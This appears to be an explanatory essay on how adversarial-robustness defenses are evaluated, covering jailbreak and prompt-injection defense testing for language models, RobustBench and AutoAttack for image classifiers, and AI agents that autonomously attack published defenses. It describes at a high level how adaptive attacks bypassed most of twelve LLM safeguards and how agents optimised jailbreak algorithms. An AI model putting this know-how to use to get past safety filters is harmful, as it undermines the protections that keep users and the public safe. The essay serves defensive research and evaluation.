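Much of the research has since moved to large language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it should refuse. A prompt injection is text that diverts a model from its user's task and may be hidden, for example, in a web page or document. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that claims about defenses against these attacks are harder to specify, and so harder to compare.

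For images, "ℓ∞, ε = 8/255" defines exactly what the attacker may do. Prompts have no agreed equivalent, since researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Some attacks then succeed trivially, such as asking a model to repeat a harmful passage that the attacker supplied. The output contains nothing new, but no common rule excludes such attacks.

The score is also less certain. Anyone can check whether a classifier called a dog a truck, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, and researchers usually leave that to another language model. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that this judge counts as successful, so it depends on the judge as well as the defense. A developer who used the same judge as a filter and blocked everything it flagged would measure a success rate of zero, even if harmful answers that the judge missed still got through. A model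 that refused every request would also score perfectly, so a claim has to cover usefulness too. Companies also update many of their models without notice, so two teams testing the same product may be testing different models.

Some of the 2019 sanity checks don't carry over to language models. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues noted that an unlimited attack on an image classifier should always succeed, so a failure means the test is faulty. Automated attacks on language models could fail even without limits, so a failure was little evidence of a faulty test. They also predicted that outsiders would re-test fewer defenses than before, because the models are expensive to run and the attacks are inefficient.

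Eight months later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reported bypassing twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. This only partly contradicts the prediction about the resources required, since the team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and ran a competition with more than 500 participants. They found no common test procedure, so they followed each original paper's, and they caution that the twelve results may not be comparable.

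Adaptive testing is still far from routine. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 20 defenses meant to keep language models to their intended behaviour. Five had a full adaptive evaluation, seven had a partial one and eight had none. Counting partial evaluations, 60% had been tested adaptively, compared with 77% (ten of thirteen) of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020. Both groups were hand-picked, so the difference may not reflect the field as a whole. Zhou and colleagues recommend following adversarial-example research by fixing the threat model, giving the attacker full knowledge of the defense, and reporting how much computing and how many queries the attack used.

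Even that would miss some errors. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines a guardrail, which is a filter placed around a language model. With the same attack, prompts, defense and judge, the guardrail's measured benefit was statistically significant in either three of four conditions or none, depending on which text filled one internal slot. The 2019 rules limit what developers may hide from the attacker. This result suggests the rules should also state what the defense gets to read.

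Schwinn and colleagues propose working on a smaller version of the problem. A developer could train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Anyone could then verify whether an attack had extracted the key. They concede that such exercises may not reflect real threats, where attackers face whole systems with filters and monitoring. They also call for community leaderboards.

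JailbreakBench, described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), is probably the closest counterpart to Robust-ML.org. Each row of its leaderboard gives the model, the defense, the attack, the attacker's access, the average number of queries and the attack's success rate, with a link to the prompts. Against one filter, a white-box attack that averaged 12.8 million queries had a 1% success rate, and a black-box attack that averaged 2,205 queries had a 0% success rate. The query counts show how much effort went into each attack. JailbreakBench also pairs every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, which exposes models that refuse both. But the leaderboard has no column for what a defense's developers claimed, so readers can't tell from it whether a successful attack refuted those claims.

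More recent projects focus on standard tests. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) proposes five fairness rules because studies differ in their assumptions about the attacker, their query budgets and how they select results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, sets out a single testing pipeline, controls the release of attack details and includes separate provisions for auditors. Robust-ML.org required open code for every analysis, a requirement that is harder to justify when the code could help someone cause serious harm.

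For its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety organisation FAR.AI tested 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided jailbreaks. It estimated the average cost of using random search to find a jailbreak that works across a whole category of harmful requests. When the search finds none, the leaderboard gives a statistical lower bound on the cost. For example, if 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so an attacker should expect to need more than 300 attempts.

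## RobustBench and the choice between standard tests and tailored attacks

Robust-ML.org published other people's attacks but ran none of its own. Croce and colleagues, who built the RobustBench leaderboard, called the site a valuable contribution but saw its reliance on community evaluations as a weakness. These came too rarely, so by 2021 the site no longer gave a full picture of the state of the art. RobustBench instead runs the same attacks on every model it accepts.

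### How RobustBench tests a model

RobustBench keeps a separate table for each combination of dataset and threat model. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet. A table for ℓ2 changes on CIFAR-10 uses a budget of 0.5. In all of these tables, the attacker knows the model completely. Fixed budgets avoid a problem on Robust-ML.org, where four ImageNet defenses had four different threat models. A few RobustBench rows use a slightly different budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255.

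The standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically and aims to increase cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. The second is the same attack with a different loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that uses only the model's outputs, so it still works when the gradients are useless.

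The change of loss counters a simple way of hiding gradients. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 doesn't alter its predictions, but it can flatten the cross-entropy. If there are two classes and the correct one's logit is higher by 2, the slope of the cross-entropy is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. After the multiplication, the gap is 200 and the slope is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The second loss divides one gap between logits by another, so the factor of 100 cancels out.

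Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, which saves work and gives the combined accuracy under all four. In the project's README, Croce and colleagues show the first two attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images, 46 of which the model classified correctly before any attack. The first attack fooled it on 19 of the 46, and the second on one of the remaining 27, which left 26 images, or 52% of the original 50. An ordinary PGD attack left 58% of the same 50 correctly classified. The 52% is lower than the model's official figure of 59.53%, but the difference means little because a sample of 50 images has a standard error of about seven points.

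The RobustBench team runs AutoAttack itself, so the scores don't depend on a developer's own testing. Developers must have a public paper and share the trained model with the team, but they don't have to make the model public. If they send only their own AutoAttack result, the team may list it temporarily and mark it as unverified.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, as it did for a model by Xiao and colleagues that uses k-winners-take-all, which deliberately makes gradients useless. The developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack cut this to 18.50%. Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop. A black-box attack shouldn't do so much better than attacks with access to the model's internals, so Croce and colleagues suspected that even 18.50% was too high. They reran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy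 fell to 7.40%.

Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the white-box attacks achieved. The leaderboard shows this warning in one column and the best known robust accuracy in another. It ranks models by the second column, which gives the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other accepted attack. For Xiao's model, that figure is 7.40%. The true robust accuracy may be even lower, since RobustBench notes that an adaptive attack reduced it to 0.16% on a different network with the same defense.

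### Defenses that RobustBench does not accept

Because a fixed set of attacks can't properly test every model, RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that make random choices when classifying an image, and models that run an optimization loop before answering. Croce and colleagues argue that such defenses, unless proven robust, often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness.

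Each exclusion also has a practical reason. When a defense has zero gradients, an attacker can use gradient-free attacks, which are usually weaker, or BPDA, which is hard to standardize because it needs a different approximation for each defense. A loop makes computing gradients difficult or very resource-intensive, and attacks on such defenses usually need hand-made losses.

Randomness makes a model harder to attack and its robust accuracy harder to define. Suppose a model labels an altered image correctly in nine runs out of ten. The image counts as robust if an attack must succeed every time, as Athalye and colleagues required in one of their tests of Xie's randomization, but not if the model must be right every time. EOT also isn't always enough to defeat a random defense.

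Several entries on Robust-ML.org would fail RobustBench's rules. Thermometer encoding has zero gradients almost everywhere, while Xie's randomization, stochastic activation pruning and pixel deflection all make random choices. Tailored attacks broke all four, so a list of the best defenses would lose nothing by omitting them. But someone who wants to know whether thermometer encoding works can find the answer beside the defense's claim on Robust-ML.org, but not on RobustBench.

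The guided denoiser, by contrast, appears to meet the rules. Plain PGD defeated it within RobustBench's perturbation budget for ImageNet, so AutoAttack would almost certainly have broken it without tailoring. These are only a handful of cases, but in them the rules separate the defenses that need a special attack from the one that doesn't.

The exclusions could still keep out a defense that works. For example, defenses that use randomness can support mathematical proofs of robustness. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable scores to a complete list and promised to lift the restrictions once reliable standard tests exist. The list is also narrower because RobustBench has no table for MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, which many of Robust-ML.org's entries used.

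RobustBench accepts models with proven robustness if they satisfy its rules. One in the CIFAR-10 table has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. The trade-off is a low natural accuracy of 44.73%.

### What a standard test catches and what it misses

In RobustBench's FAQ, Croce and colleagues explain that the older Robust-ML.org focuses on adaptive evaluations, which have been very useful but are "very time-consuming and not standardized by definition". They argue that one can mostly estimate robustness accurately without adaptive evaluations if one restricts the kinds of model. They also welcome adaptive evaluations and better attacks from outside, which they regard as complementary to AutoAttack.

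The bottom of the CIFAR-10 table supports the case for a standard test. Four defended models keep less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack, including one from the ICCV 2019 conference and one from ICLR 2020. Nobody had to design an attack for each of these models, whereas on a register the claims made for them would have stood until a volunteer attacked them.

The standard test did worse near the top of the leaderboard. RobustBench lists several defenses that add a component to an already robust model. MeanSparse removes small variations from a network's internal values, and Stable Neural ODE adds a block that behaves like a stable physical system. The table below compares each combination with its base model, which the leaderboard also lists. All figures are for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

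| Added component and base model | Dataset | Base model, best known | Combination, AutoAttack | Combination, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on Bartoldson (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on Peng (2023) | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on Wang (2023) | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable Neural ODE on Rebuffi (2021) | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

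Under AutoAttack, every component seemed to improve its base model, by 1.0 to 4.7 points. After a further attack, every combination scored below its base model. Both scores are upper bounds, so this doesn't prove that the components do harm. On its AutoAttack score, MeanSparse would have led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tables, but it is second in both.

The extra attacks were ordinary. PGD with BPDA was enough for MeanSparse, and for Stable Neural ODE the attacker reused adversarial examples made on the base model. AutoAttack's warning column marks Stable Neural ODE as potentially unreliable but not MeanSparse, so it can't be relied on to flag every model that needs a closer look. For nearly a third of the CIFAR-10 models, the entry in that column is "Unknown".

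It is harder to tell how often AutoAttack overestimates robustness. Of the 98 defended models in the CIFAR-10 table, 16 have a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack score. For twelve of these, the lower figure comes from the developers' own evaluation and differs by less than 0.4 points. The other four (Xiao's model, Stable Neural ODE and the two MeanSparse models) lost between 2.2 and 11.1 points. The remaining 82 show no difference, but for many of them the reason may only be that nobody has submitted a tailored attack. RobustBench depends on volunteers for these attacks, as Robust-ML.org did, although its models have at least passed a serious first test.

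A fixed test can also lead to overfitting. A developer who runs AutoAttack after every change and keeps the changes that raise the score will tend to select for models that resist its four attacks, even without meaning to. Attacks can also overfit to the models they are tested on. Researchers had tried so many attacks on two well-known models, one by Mądry and colleagues, that Croce and colleagues worried new attacks were being tuned to those two. RobustBench therefore offers most of its models for download, so people can test an attack on many defenses.

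AutoAttack scores need particular care when they come from models that RobustBench would not accept. The multi-resolution self-ensemble did well under AutoAttack but was then broken by a tailored attack. It adds random noise, which RobustBench's rules exclude, so its developers had used the standard test without the restrictions that make it trustworthy.

### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 was still a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 73.71% and its natural accuracy as 93.68%. It is a very large network trained with 300 million synthetic images.

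The Mądry defense claims 46% robust accuracy on Robust-ML.org and ranks 79th on RobustBench with 44.04%. Eight years of attacks have lowered its claimed figure by only about two points, while newer models have overtaken it by almost 30 points. Croce and colleagues observed in 2021 that the leading entries were still variants of adversarial training with additions such as more data.

The leaderboard can understate how much robustness reduces natural accuracy, because the undefended model at the bottom of the table is a much smaller network than the leader. It scores 94.78%, only 1.1 points more than the leader. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same architecture and finds gaps of 4.8 to 7.8 points where a direct match exists.

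Neither the CIFAR-10 nor the CIFAR-100 table had an entry from 2025 or 2026. On the project's page, Croce and colleagues describe the leaderboard as actively maintained, but the latest item under "News" is from May 2022. RobustBench's top score may therefore no longer be the highest that anyone has achieved.

### Attacks by AI agents

Both projects ran short of people willing to design attacks. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, but AI agents that read and write code have since made that claim worth testing. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how many published defenses an agent can defeat on its own.

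The researchers began with 612,495 papers, almost everything posted on a preprint server in ten years. They used software filters to cut these to 1,652 that might describe a defense, then picked out 211 varied defenses with public code. Most of that code no longer ran, even after a few hours of work on each defense, usually because it needed outdated libraries or lacked instructions. They ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers. Robust-ML.org required every defense to have open code, but this was a weaker safeguard than it looked because unmaintained code stops working.

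The benchmark also includes 24 defenses from a self-study course, rewritten to be short and easy to analyse. Comparing the two groups shows how much of the difficulty comes from messy research code.

For each defense, the agent can receive the paper, the source code, a working function that runs the defense, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It has to return altered images that stay within the budget. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. There is no limit on computing or failed attempts. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half the defense's accuracy on unaltered images.

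This definition of success differs from a break because it ignores what the defense's developers claimed. If a defense had 90% natural accuracy and a claimed 80% accuracy under attack, an attack that reduced it to 50% would break it badly. The benchmark would still record a failed attack, because 50% is above half the natural accuracy, or 45%. An attack can also count as a success without disproving any claim. One adversarially trained model on RobustBench has a natural accuracy of 86.11% and keeps 41.47% under AutoAttack. An attack that only reproduced the second figure would succeed, even if the developers had claimed no more than that. The fixed budget may also exceed the one a defense was designed for.

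Carlini and colleagues gave their agent four tasks in order. With the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it ran 31 of the 51 research implementations on an image, made 22 differentiable, took a single step along the gradient for 13, and extended this to many steps for 11. Those 11 were its successful attacks, a rate of about 21%. It defeated 13 of the 24 course defenses, or 54%.

Many failures had more to do with software than with security. No model defeated any of the 16 defenses that used TensorFlow 1, an old version of a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. The agents also failed at the step that makes an attack adaptive, and never found the right remedy when gradients were obfuscated. One agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the image's pixels, which doesn't help find an adversarial example.

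Results improved within months. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* that Claude Opus 4 defeated 30% of the research implementations, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the course defenses, the two models scored 79% and 75%, so testing only on these easier exercises would have hidden most of the improvement. An ensemble of agents reached 37% on the research code and 87% on the course defenses. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and language models have since become far better at long programming tasks, so the figures almost certainly understate what agents can do now.

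More recent evidence comes from attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly modified and tested attack algorithms until the algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods on jailbreak and prompt-injection benchmarks. Improving an attack against a measurable score is a large part of tailoring it to a defense, though it differs from working out why that defense resists the attack.

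Cost would hardly be an obstacle, since the agents in the first version of AutoAdvExBench cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. At those prices, one attempt on each of the 22 rows on Robust-ML.org's two pages would have cost between $11 and $82. Carlini already publishes the agents' logs in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, in a table that looks much like a register, with the defense, the attacking model and a column headed "Attacked?".

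Someone would still have to check each result before entering it as an analysis. Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack in their benchmark is not conclusive evidence against a defense, since they may have used a simplified version of the defense or poor settings. Checking a result would mean running the attack on the developers' own model, under their stated threat model, and measuring how much the attack changed each input.
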